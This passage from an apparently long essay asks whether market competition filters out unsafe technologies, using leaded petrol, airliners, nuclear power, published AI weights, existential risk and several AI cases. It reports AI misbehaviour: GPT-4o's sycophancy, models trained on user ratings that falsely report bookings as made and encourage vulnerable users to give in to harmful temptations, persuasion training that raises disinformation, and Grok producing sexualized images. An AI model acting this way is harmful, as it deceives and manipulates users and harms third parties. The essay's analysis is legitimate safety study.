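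Many poorer countries took longer. In 2002, when UNEP began to coordinate an international campaign, 117 countries still used leaded petrol. *Finally, the end of leaded gas* (Lobet, 2021) describes country-by-country work by a partnership of 73 members, including industry groups, governments and charities. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using leaded petrol in 2006. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, 97 years after the deaths at the refinery. UNEP estimates that the phase-out prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year (DW, *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol*, 2021). The figure comes from the organization that led the campaign, and nobody can count such deaths directly, but even a tenth of that number would be a very large harm for customers to have ignored.

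Companies helped at the end, since refineries had to change what they produced and industry groups joined the partnership. But they did so after governments had decided to get rid of lead, and there is little sign that drivers' preferences would have led companies to remove it.

### Airliners

Boudry and Friederich give aviation as an example of a technology that became safer under competition. Recent figures support the claim that it became safer, but they don't show whether competition was the cause. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board. Two crashes caused more than 77 per cent of those deaths, so a single year's figures can mislead. Over longer periods, the rate improved from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million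 in 2021–2025.

Passengers are well placed to punish an unsafe airline because crashes make the news, their own lives are at risk, and on many routes they can choose another airline. Boudry and Friederich think that passengers' desire for safety has been the dominant pressure on airlines, which publish their safety records and investigate accidents partly to reassure customers.

But passengers can't easily tell a safe airline from a fairly dangerous one. At the current accident rate, someone who takes ten flights a year would fly for about 560,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident. Even a clean record is only weak evidence that an airline is safe. An airline of average safety that makes half a million flights a year has about a 64 per cent chance of going five years without a fatal accident, and one that is twice as dangerous, with as many flights, has about a 41 per cent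 chance. Customers may therefore punish an unlucky airline and reward a careless one.

Investigators can learn much more from a single accident, because they look for its cause. International rules require governments to investigate, but IATA found that only 63 per cent of the reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 met those obligations. The figure was 19 per cent in Africa, which also had the highest accident rate, and 81 per cent in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries. Those countries still averaged 2.26 accidents per million flights in 2021–2025, compared with 1.27 worldwide, so completing reports isn't enough. An investigation in one region also benefits others, since airlines around the world use the same types of aircraft.

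After an investigation, a manufacturer can modify aircraft already in service and airlines can retrain their pilots, whereas the sea in Alain's example can only sink a boat. These changes make flying safer even if no airline loses a customer. In the Price equation, they belong to the transmission term, not to selection. Much of aviation's progress probably came from repairing designs that stayed in use.

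Regulators act before passengers have any evidence about safety to learn from. They test new types of aircraft, license pilots and can ground a fleet. IATA, the airlines' trade association, also runs a safety audit. Airlines on its register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for the rest. The audit may well help, but careful airlines are probably more likely to join. The two groups also differ in where they fly and which aircraft they use, and propeller-driven turboprops had about four times the accident rate of jets.

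On the role of courts, Boudry and Friederich mention the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, Scotland. The attack exposed serious failures in the airline's security and led to expensive settlements, which contributed to its bankruptcy. Pan Am had been in financial trouble for years, so although this looks like selection removing an unsafe company, we can't tell whether a healthier airline with the same security would have survived. Pan Am's removal was also partly due to the lawsuits, which made it pay for the harm.

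### Nuclear power

Nuclear power has also become safer, according to Boudry and Friederich. They rank it among the safest energy sources by expected deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents and waste. They also point to improvements in core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year of serious damage to a reactor's fuel. There have been too few accidents to measure this reliably, so engineers calculate it from the ways a reactor could fail. The estimate is useful for comparing designs, but it can be wrong if the engineers have missed a way the reactor could fail.

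Households could have done little to bring about this improvement, since most don't know which power station supplies them. The companies that buy reactors have a stronger reason to care. The reactor that melted down at Three Mile Island in 1979 had been in commercial service for only about three months, and its owners lost it. Buyers can see such a loss, trace it to the reactor and bear it themselves, so the cost premise holds for part of the damage.

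The claim that markets remove dangerous designs holds less well when the damage falls on a reactor's neighbours. Since 1957, a federal law has limited how much American reactor owners must pay after an accident, so the threat of lawsuits puts less pressure on them. Much of the remaining pressure comes from regulators, who require safety systems and inspect reactors. Boudry and Friederich note that regulators can concentrate on well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, and trace the combinations of faults that might lead to one.

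Critics once predicted that competition would make reactors cheaper and more dangerous, and Boudry and Friederich are right that this didn't happen. But for much of the industry's history, many electricity companies were regulated monopolies or state-owned, so the record isn't a very good test of what competition does. Boudry and Friederich themselves claim only that competition need not erode safety if consumer preferences, strict regulation and liability determine what succeeds, which is a weak version of the filter argument.

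Most power reactors use ordinary water, known as light water, to cool the fuel. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) attributes their success largely to the US Navy's decision to develop them for submarines, which gave them a long head start when a civilian market appeared. He describes light water as a technology that people consider inferior to others, though this judgement is about its overall merits, not specifically its safety. Later improvements made the established design safer, but they don't show that competition originally picked the safest one.

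Competition between energy sources hasn't reliably favoured safety either. Coal kills many more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, mainly through air pollution, but it produces about a third of the world's electricity, compared with roughly a tenth from nuclear power. By Wildavsky's reasoning about nuclear energy, coal should have lost business because of the deaths it causes, but most of the people who breathe the smoke can't make the power station pay for the harm.

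## Errors found too late or that no one survives

Leaded petrol eventually disappeared, but only after people almost everywhere had breathed its lead for decades, so the filter argument's speed premise was false in this case. A worse design could make the survival premise false by doing so much damage that nobody is left to learn from it.

### How far a design spreads before anyone knows

Suppose the number of copies of a new product in use doubles every two months and people recognize its harm after twelve. By then the number has doubled six times, to 2⁶ = 64 times its starting value. In general, if the number doubles every *d* months and recognition takes *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*d*. Recognizing the harm after six months would reduce this factor from 64 to 8, as would slowing the spread so that the number doubled every four months.

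Early reports can also make a delayed harm look rare. The product might make every user ill, but only a year after first use. By the time the first 1,000 fell ill, it would have 64,000 users, so the illness would seem to affect fewer than 2 per cent of them. If a single use were enough to cause it, the other 63,000 would fall ill even if the government banned the product that day.

One advantage of fast growth is that it makes rare harms easier to notice. A harm that strikes one user in 10,000 within a few days is easy to miss among 1,000 users, but produces about 100 cases among a million. This helps only with harms that appear quickly. Environmental damage often appears slowly, and the philosopher Hans Jonas observed in *Technology and Responsibility* (1980) that nobody suspected how vulnerable nature was to technology until the damage had begun to show.

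### Why nobody can recall published weights

When a car maker recalls a faulty model, it stops production and repairs or takes back the cars it can find, and the rest eventually rust. Even without a recall, a bad hammer design disappears some years after production ends, because hammers wear out.

An AI company can do something similar if it keeps a model on its own computers. Customers send requests and receive answers but never hold the model itself, so the company can switch it off for everyone. Other developers publish a model's weights, which are most of its parameters, for anyone to download and run. Each copy is exact, costs almost nothing to make and doesn't wear out. The developer can take the file off its website but can't delete the copies other people have downloaded.

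In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA language models. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta tried to get links to the files taken down, but the people who had already downloaded the weights kept their copies.

The filter argument is weaker for published AI models, because a model that loses to its rivals need not die out. It could fall from half of all use to a millionth and still be available to anyone who wanted it. The developer also can't repair copies people already have, the way an aircraft manufacturer can modify planes in service. It can only offer a corrected version, and people who like the fault can keep the old one.

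For many harms, it matters little that copies of a dangerous model remain available. A model that gives bad medical advice does little harm once hardly anyone uses it. The problem is much more serious if one user with one copy could cause a disaster. Even then the danger may fade, because large models need expensive hardware and people may repair the weaknesses that an old model could exploit. Publishing weights also lets outside researchers look for faults, so they may be found sooner. But a developer who finds a severe danger after publishing the weights cannot recall them.

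Scientific results are just as hard to take back. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half the vaccinated ones. The work soon appeared in the open literature, although scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier.

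### Growth that ends in ruin

A design can also look successful right up to a failure that ends everything. For example, a lineage might have a 90 per cent chance of doubling each year and a 10 per cent chance of dying out. Its average yearly growth factor is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, yet its chance of lasting ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and its chance of lasting fifty is about half of 1 per cent. The average size after ten years is 357 times the starting size, because about a third of such lineages have grown to 1,024 times their starting size and the rest have died out.

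If a hundred such lineages survive or die out independently, we should expect about 35 to be alive after ten years. Together they would be 357 times as large as the original hundred. The chance that all hundred have died out is less than one in a billion billion. The average of 1.8 is therefore a reasonable guide to how the hundred will do over the decade, but a bad guide for a single lineage, because there are no others to replace it if it dies out.

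Competition between many lineages can even favour the reckless ones. If another hundred lineages are careful, growing by 50 per cent a year and never dying out, each will be about 58 times its starting size after ten years. By then nearly two-thirds of the reckless hundred will have died out, but the survivors' combined size will still be about six times that of the careful hundred.

The risks have to stay independent as a lineage grows. Suppose that every time a lineage doubles, half of it moves to a new island and faces its own dangers from then on. Let *q* be the chance that a founding lineage eventually dies out. Either the founder dies in the first year, with probability 0.1, or it doubles and both halves eventually die out, with probability 0.9*q*². So *q* = 0.1 + 0.9*q*², and the relevant solution is one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. If both halves stay on the same island and share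 every disaster, they are certain to die out eventually. In both cases, the lineage grows by an average factor of 1.8 a year.

Wildavsky's case for trial and error depends on a failure in one place leaving others unharmed. The species in which evolutionary suicide on one island left other islands untouched depended on the same independence. Having several AI companies doesn't give us this protection if a failure at one of them could harm everybody, even though they may have separate owners and models.

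### Jonas on small steps and large stakes

Jonas built an ethical argument on a similar contrast in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984). He argued that evolution works through small changes and never risks everything at once, so life can survive countless mistakes. Modern technology, in his view, loses that safety by compressing many small steps into a few enormous ones. Jonas also thought that people lose much of their freedom to correct a technology once they have taken the first step, because it gains a momentum of its own. Arthur's model of lock-in describes one way this can happen.

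Jonas overstated how safe evolution is. A single mutation that produces a driving Y chromosome can endanger a whole species, and cyanobacteria changed the air for every other living thing. His contrast between evolution and technology is more accurate for typical mutations, and for life as a whole, since some species have always survived when others died out. Designers can also work in small steps, as violin makers did for centuries, but they lose the protection he describes when they change a great deal at once and use the result everywhere.

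Jonas argued that, because distant effects are uncertain, we should pay more attention to a prophecy of doom than to a prophecy of bliss. This rule appears among the German extracts in the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas*. He added that averting the greatest evil may sometimes justify staking everything other people have, but achieving the greatest good never does. On this view, a country might risk its existence to resist annihilation, but nobody may risk humanity's existence to make life better. Jonas thought this ruled out the great gambles of technology, because people take them for progress and not to rescue anyone.

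The distinction between rescue and progress is hard to apply. Someone who develops a crop to prevent blindness is improving on what exists, but also relieving something that the people going blind may find unbearable. Learning from the warnings that Jonas wanted people to heed is also difficult. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review of his book in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his remark that people make a prophecy of doom "to avert its coming", so it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards. That is fair to people whose warnings worked, but a false alarm also ends with no disaster, so we need other evidence to tell the two apart, such as measurements of the danger itself.

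### Bostrom on disasters without a second attempt

Bostrom's 2002 paper argues more directly against relying on trial and error. He defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People learned to manage epidemics, car accidents and poisonous foods because these happened many times and left survivors. People can't learn this way from an existential catastrophe, so they would have to foresee it and pay to prevent it. Bostrom adds that markets may provide too little prevention, since everybody benefits whether or not they have paid.

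Bostrom considers the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, to be the first existential risk that people created. Some had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom argues that a risk exists, in the sense that matters for decisions, if the best available knowledge can't rule it out. The physicists addressed the worry by calculation, since they could not safely have tested it by exploding a bomb.

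An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) rejects this outlook, arguing that people are neither powerful enough to make a weapon that could kill everyone nor too weak to recover from errors in the normal advance of science and technology. This may well be true of most errors, but the essay assumes that people would survive all of them, which is the point in dispute. Past recoveries can't prove it, because they involved only errors from which people could recover.

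Small failures are a better reason for hope. If a technology usually fails in minor ways before it fails disastrously, engineers can learn from the minor failures, as airlines learn from near misses. Bostrom's argument then applies only to the final disaster, which the engineers may be able to prevent. But this works only if the small failures have the same causes as the disaster and somebody acts on them.

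In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. We haven't drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, not wisdom. He also points out that we can't put a ball back, because we "cannot un-invent."

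Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Nobody knew this in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that a bomb could instead be made from a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. In that case, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling some of them why, which would have spread the secret further. Even if the government had closed every physics department, scientists abroad would have made the same discovery.

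Hardly anybody would want such a bomb, so by the usual measure its fitness would be very low. But a few people would use it, including some who didn't care whether they survived. They would destroy cities before governments could confiscate the glass, and people would still know how to make the bomb afterward. A dangerous design can therefore destroy the population it competes in without winning the competition.

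Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals or governing itself globally. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

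Some of the remedies Bostrom discusses, such as constant surveillance of everyone, are themselves alarming. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on his hypothesis, notes that under the hypothesis a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh political liberty as well as technological progress. A permanent worldwide police state might count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's own definition.

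### What a record of survival can tell us

Engler and Fischer (2024) argue in *Drawing blanks and winning* that if the urn does contain a black ball, we need to assess the risk of drawing it. People have survived a great many draws, but this is limited evidence that the risk is low, because nobody would be left to look back on a draw that killed everyone.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which is mainly about natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, shows how this could mislead us. If 200 planets like Earth each had a 50 per cent chance of a giant eruption, about 100 would have one. If intelligent life had a 10 per cent chance of surviving an eruption, it would survive on about ten of those planets, as well as on the 100 that had none. Only ten of the 110 planets with anyone to study the past, or 9 per cent, would have an eruption in their history.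 Someone who took 9 per cent as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

If eruptions always killed everyone, any planet that still had inhabitants would show no eruptions during their history, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that we should have no confidence in probabilities estimated from the historical record for events that would certainly kill everyone.

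Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the argument for an anthropic shadow leaves out half the evidence. If you look for centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives tell you almost nothing about the diet, because you chose them for their age. But if you choose young people on the diet at random and they all live to be 100, you have learned something about the diet. Thomas thinks life's survival on Earth is more like the second case. Life is more likely to last on a planet where eruptions are rare, so its survival here is evidence that they are rare on Earth.

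In his version of the model, this exactly cancels the bias. Let *P* be the chance of an eruption in each period and *Q* the known chance that life survives one. The probability of a particular history of *n* periods with *k* eruptions, all survived, is *P*ᵏ(1 − *P*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ*Q*ᵏ. We compare how well the history supports two values of *P* by dividing its probability under one by its probability under the other. *Q*ᵏ appears in both and cancels, leaving the same calculation as for a coin that lands heads *k* times in *n* tosses. Ten periods without an eruption have a probability of about 1 in 1,000 if *P* is 0.5, but about 60 per cent if *P* is 0.05, so such a history strongly supports the lower value.

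Thomas's reasoning seems right for this model, although it treats our own existence as evidence, which not all philosophers accept. On this reasoning, a long record of survival is evidence about dangers that were present throughout. But Thomas also says that we have little to go on when a catastrophe would be of a new kind, and most dangers from technology are new in this way.

Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If the chance of an all-out nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would be about 44 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would be about 92 per cent. Our survival so far is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one. Yet over the next century, the higher figure implies a 63 per cent chance of such a war and the lower one about 10 per cent. Our survival since the release of an AI model last month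 is much weaker evidence about that model's risk.

### Precaution also costs lives

If experience can't warn us in time, we might act before there is proof of danger. In a July 2026 exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, three scientists defended this approach against Maarten Boudry, who co-wrote *The Selfish Machine?* They had warned that AI might begin to evolve beyond human control, and he thought they had overstated how close this was.

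Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, invoke the precautionary principle as expressed in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a serious or irreversible threat. They also argue that, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. The Rio wording doesn't require this, and its mention of cost leaves room to weigh one measure against another.

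In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that precaution has often done more harm than good, because people who forbid a technology also lose its benefits. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, and opposition to Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop that supplies vitamin A, for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. He also cites the countries that suspended the AstraZeneca COVID vaccine for fear of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots.

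Boudry doesn't show how he arrived at these numbers, and the one for Golden Rice is probably the least reliable, since breeders also had trouble producing varieties that yielded well. But the death toll from coal supports his general point about nuclear power. He is also right that the precautionary principle may contradict itself. Stopping a technology can have a catastrophic worst case too, such as a pandemic that the technology would have helped end. A rule to always avoid the worst imaginable outcome may therefore forbid both developing the technology and stopping it.

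His examples differ from ruin because society can still learn from those mistakes and correct them, whereas nobody can correct a mistake that ends civilization. A government can restart a vaccination programme or build the reactors it once cancelled, though the people who died in the meantime are a permanent loss.

Boudry accepts much of this. He notes that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, allows for an "anti-catastrophe principle" when a risk is truly terrible and irreversible. Boudry agrees that if the most worried experts are right, even immense benefits would not justify the risk. He also supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. He still disagrees mainly about whether those experts are right. He argues that judging what an AI system might want requires biology and psychology as well as computer science. This complicates a rule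 based on the range of expert opinion, because the worst outcome in that range depends on who counts as an expert.

### When nobody knows the probability of ruin

Whether a precaution is worthwhile can depend on a very small change in the probability of ruin. Suppose a precaution prevents benefits that would have saved 100,000 lives a year, and ruin would kill all 8 billion people now alive. The precaution saves lives on average if it reduces the yearly chance of ruin by more than 1 in 80,000 (100,000 divided by 8 billion). Including future generations would lower this threshold. Nobody can estimate the risk from a new technology nearly that accurately.

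The same arithmetic would let anyone with a frightening story demand enormous sacrifices, because it is hard to prove that any danger is below 1 in 80,000. The IEET essay compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation is supposed to make belief in God rational even for someone who doubts that God exists. So the possibility of a catastrophe alone can't justify every precaution. There should also be some evidence for the steps leading to it, such as tests showing that a model can do what the story requires.

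However, not knowing the probability doesn't support the filter argument. If nobody knows whether people would survive an error, we can't assume they would just because the worst hasn't happened yet.

It also makes sense to take reversible steps first. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers for a year can still publish the weights if testing and experience go well. The delay is a drawback, especially for researchers and small companies that need to run the model themselves. If the developer instead publishes at once and a severe danger appears six months later, it can warn people and help them defend themselves, but it can't get the copies back.

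## What users and buyers have favoured in AI systems

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to replace GPT-4o, the AI model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, with a new version that flattered people more. By the following Monday, people had noticed the fault and OpenAI was restoring the old version, which it could do because the model ran on its own computers. Users' ratings had helped to cause the fault, and the users who tried the new version before its release had liked it, so its removal within days is weaker support for the filter argument than it first appears.

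### The GPT-4o update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two accounts of what happened, explains that the company has a model write replies, scores them on several "reward signals", such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. For the April version, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear).

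Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of people who still had the old one. The users who tried it seemed to like it. The company's automatic tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

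Once everyone had the new version, it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

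Test users approved of the model that the public complained about a few days later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who rate them, so that replies look better without being better. A compliment is pleasant when you read it alone, but after the release people posted their conversations online, and anyone could see that ChatGPT was also calling other people's bad ideas brilliant. The harm probably became visible because so many people had the model at once, the same advantage of rapid spread discussed earlier for rare illnesses.

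Public outcry only works against flattery that is extreme enough to be funny. It removed an unusually sycophantic version of GPT-4o but left milder ones in use. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before that update, and an ordinary version from November 2024 already sided with people who most others thought were in the wrong.

OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems like sycophancy as a reason to block a release even when users' ratings look good. This is sensible, but it replaces selection by users with the developer's judgement.

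### Training a model on its users' approval

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation how training on users' approval could go wrong. The researchers started with a small model from Meta that already behaved safely in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model to produce more of what earned a thumbs up, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

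In one set of conversations, users wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when told about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In another set, users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft and gave good ratings to replies that supported giving in, and within a few rounds of training the model was encouraging users to do so.

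Williams and colleagues then made most of the users in these therapy-like conversations respond well to honest advice. Even when only 2 per cent rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize and encourage those users, while giving everyone else normal advice. A developer who looked at average ratings or read a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Filtering bad conversations out of the training data helped somewhat, but sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation instead.

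The researchers had designed these users to reward bad behaviour, and the background notes on the vulnerable ones contained hints that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Real vulnerable people may be harder to identify. The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but it did not measure how many there are. The April update was much milder, but its developer had also rewarded the model for pleasing people, and the model became too eager to please.

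The booking example also shows why the timing of feedback matters. A real traveller would be furious to find out at the airport that she had no ticket. But she would have given her thumbs up days earlier, and the training used only ratings given during the conversation.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Thousands of people signed petitions against this, and others campaigned online under the slogan "#keep4o", but the company went ahead.

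OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Even 0.1 per cent of 500 million users is half a million people, and the figure understates how many would have liked to choose GPT-4o, because most users had free accounts and couldn't. But most people who could choose it didn't, which suggests that the company's default setting had more effect on which model people used than their own preferences did.

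The campaigners talked about warmth and help with creative writing. They were not asking for the April version, and few would have said they wanted flattery. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the warmth was the same trait as the sycophancy. If a model is pleasant to talk to partly because it rarely disagrees, the separability premise is doubtful, and a developer who removes the sycophancy will also lose some of what people liked.

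By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o, several families had sued the company, claiming that conversations with ChatGPT had contributed to suicides. OpenAI gave low use as its reason, so we don't know whether the lawsuits influenced the decision. Either way, the people who cared most about GPT-4o were trying to preserve it.

### What flattery does to people who like it

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people prefer flattery when it makes their judgement worse. The researchers first measured how common flattery is in 11 AI models, using posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and strangers tell them whether they were in the wrong. They gave the models 2,000 posts in which the verdict went against the writer. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of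 cases.

The human figure for these posts is zero only because the researchers chose posts that people had condemned. A fairer comparison comes from about 3,000 general requests for advice, where the models also endorsed what the user had done or planned much more often than human advisers did. The models were less consistent when users described harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. They endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time when they clearly took a side, but the typical model did so for only about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements.

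The three experiments on people involved 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

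| | Imagined dispute, style of reply varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants rated flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality than critical ones. They also trusted the flattering model more, and in the two experiments that used only AI advisers they were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. These percentages compare average ratings on a seven-point scale. Yet when participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read flattery.

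These results count strongly against the visibility premise. In the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025), participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. People who think they have received an honest opinion have no reason to look for another adviser. Labelling replies as coming from an AI or a human didn't protect participants either. They trusted replies labelled as AI less, but the flattery influenced them just as much.

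The premise that the harm falls on the user also fails, partly because other people bear some of it. If a man decides after talking to a chatbot that he owes his sister no apology, she suffers too, although she never used the chatbot.

The experiments lacked a neutral adviser for comparison. In the live chats, the alternative to flattery was a model instructed to find the person's behaviour "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", even though some of those people may have been in the right. So harsh criticism may explain part of the difference, and people who prefer flattery to harsh criticism might still prefer a fair adviser to either. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral comparison hard to design.

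The study also measured what people said they would do after one session, whereas fitness depends on which models they use over months. People may tire of a model that always agrees with them. Still, harm and the intention to return rose together, so the covariance in the Price equation, which must be negative for the filter argument to hold, was probably positive. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and they recommend that regulators require tests for sycophancy before release.

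### Models that compete for customers, votes and attention

Flattery is aimed at the user, but a company that uses a model to persuade other people will favour whichever model persuades best. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this with two small models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between two messages.

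El and Zou trained the models to write more like the winners. In a variant, they also trained the models to predict what the audience had thought of each message. Another language model then checked the messages for false or harmful content, such as claims about a product that its description didn't support. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as made of soft silicone, which the description didn't mention. In another, a model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the reported figure was 78.

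Training usually made the models both more persuasive and less honest. Bad behaviour increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, which covered two models, two training methods and five measures of bad behaviour, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent while the model won 57.5 per cent of contests against its untrained version.

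In both exceptions, disinformation in Llama's social media posts became less common as the posts became more popular. The pattern was also weaker when El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and education. The trained models again won more contests, but bad behaviour increased in only 13 of the 20 comparisons. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric, which El and Zou count as harmful, still increased every time. So whether competition for an audience rewards falsehood depends on what the audience likes.

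The simulated gains carried over to people in the one case the researchers checked. Human participants compared pairs of product descriptions by Llama and preferred the trained version's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent.

For that version of Llama, the share of misleading pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. El and Zou correctly describe this as a 14 per cent increase, but it amounts to about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. If each of these extra pitches was certain to win, instead of having an even chance, the model's win rate would rise by only 0.16 percentage points. It actually rose by 5.93. Unless the checking model missed a great many false claims, nearly all the gain must have come from something else, such as a livelier style.

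Here the dishonesty looks more like a hitchhiking gene than the sickle-cell variant. It spread along with a useful trait and contributed little to its success, so a developer might remove it cheaply, for example by checking each pitch against the product description. El and Zou suggest using such checks during training, though they warn that no set of checks will catch everything. But the company that profits from the pitches has to want to do this. When the researchers tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, OpenAI's system blocked the job, but they met no similar barrier for sales or social media.

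Real audiences can also punish some lies that simulated audiences can't. A customer who receives a plastic watch case instead of a silicone one can return it and leave a bad review, but a reader who sees the wrong death toll will probably never find out, and loses nothing by believing it.

### Sexualized images made with Grok

The users in these experiments didn't know that the models were harming or misleading them, but many users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, knew what they were asking for. In the winter of 2025–26, they replied to photographs of women, and in some cases of children, by asking Grok to undress the person or put her in a bikini, and Grok posted the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000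 that appeared to show children.

The visibility premise held almost perfectly. Anyone could see each image and the account that had requested it, and the victims complained immediately. The cost premise failed because the harm was an externality. It was an unusual one because the harm to the woman in the photograph was part of what the user was asking for, whereas a factory's customers don't want the pollution.

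The company's early response shows how weak the commercial pressure was. On 9 January 2026, it restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of images and made requesters easier to trace, but it also made image generation a paid feature. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, about three weeks after the flood of images began, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

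The European Commission opened its own investigation later in January, and the European Union amended its AI law to ban systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, nearly 11 months after the worst of the episode. Three weeks is fast compared with the 97 years that leaded petrol lasted after the refinery deaths, but it was long enough to produce millions of images that other people could copy and keep. There is little sign that Grok's users would have ended the episode themselves.

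Some of the pressure may have been commercial. Advertisers dislike appearing beside such pictures, and app stores can remove an app. These buyers and business partners have reputations to protect, so they may care about a harm that users enjoy. Their influence is hard to separate from that of governments, because the complaints all came in the same fortnight.

### Evidence that buyers make AI better behaved

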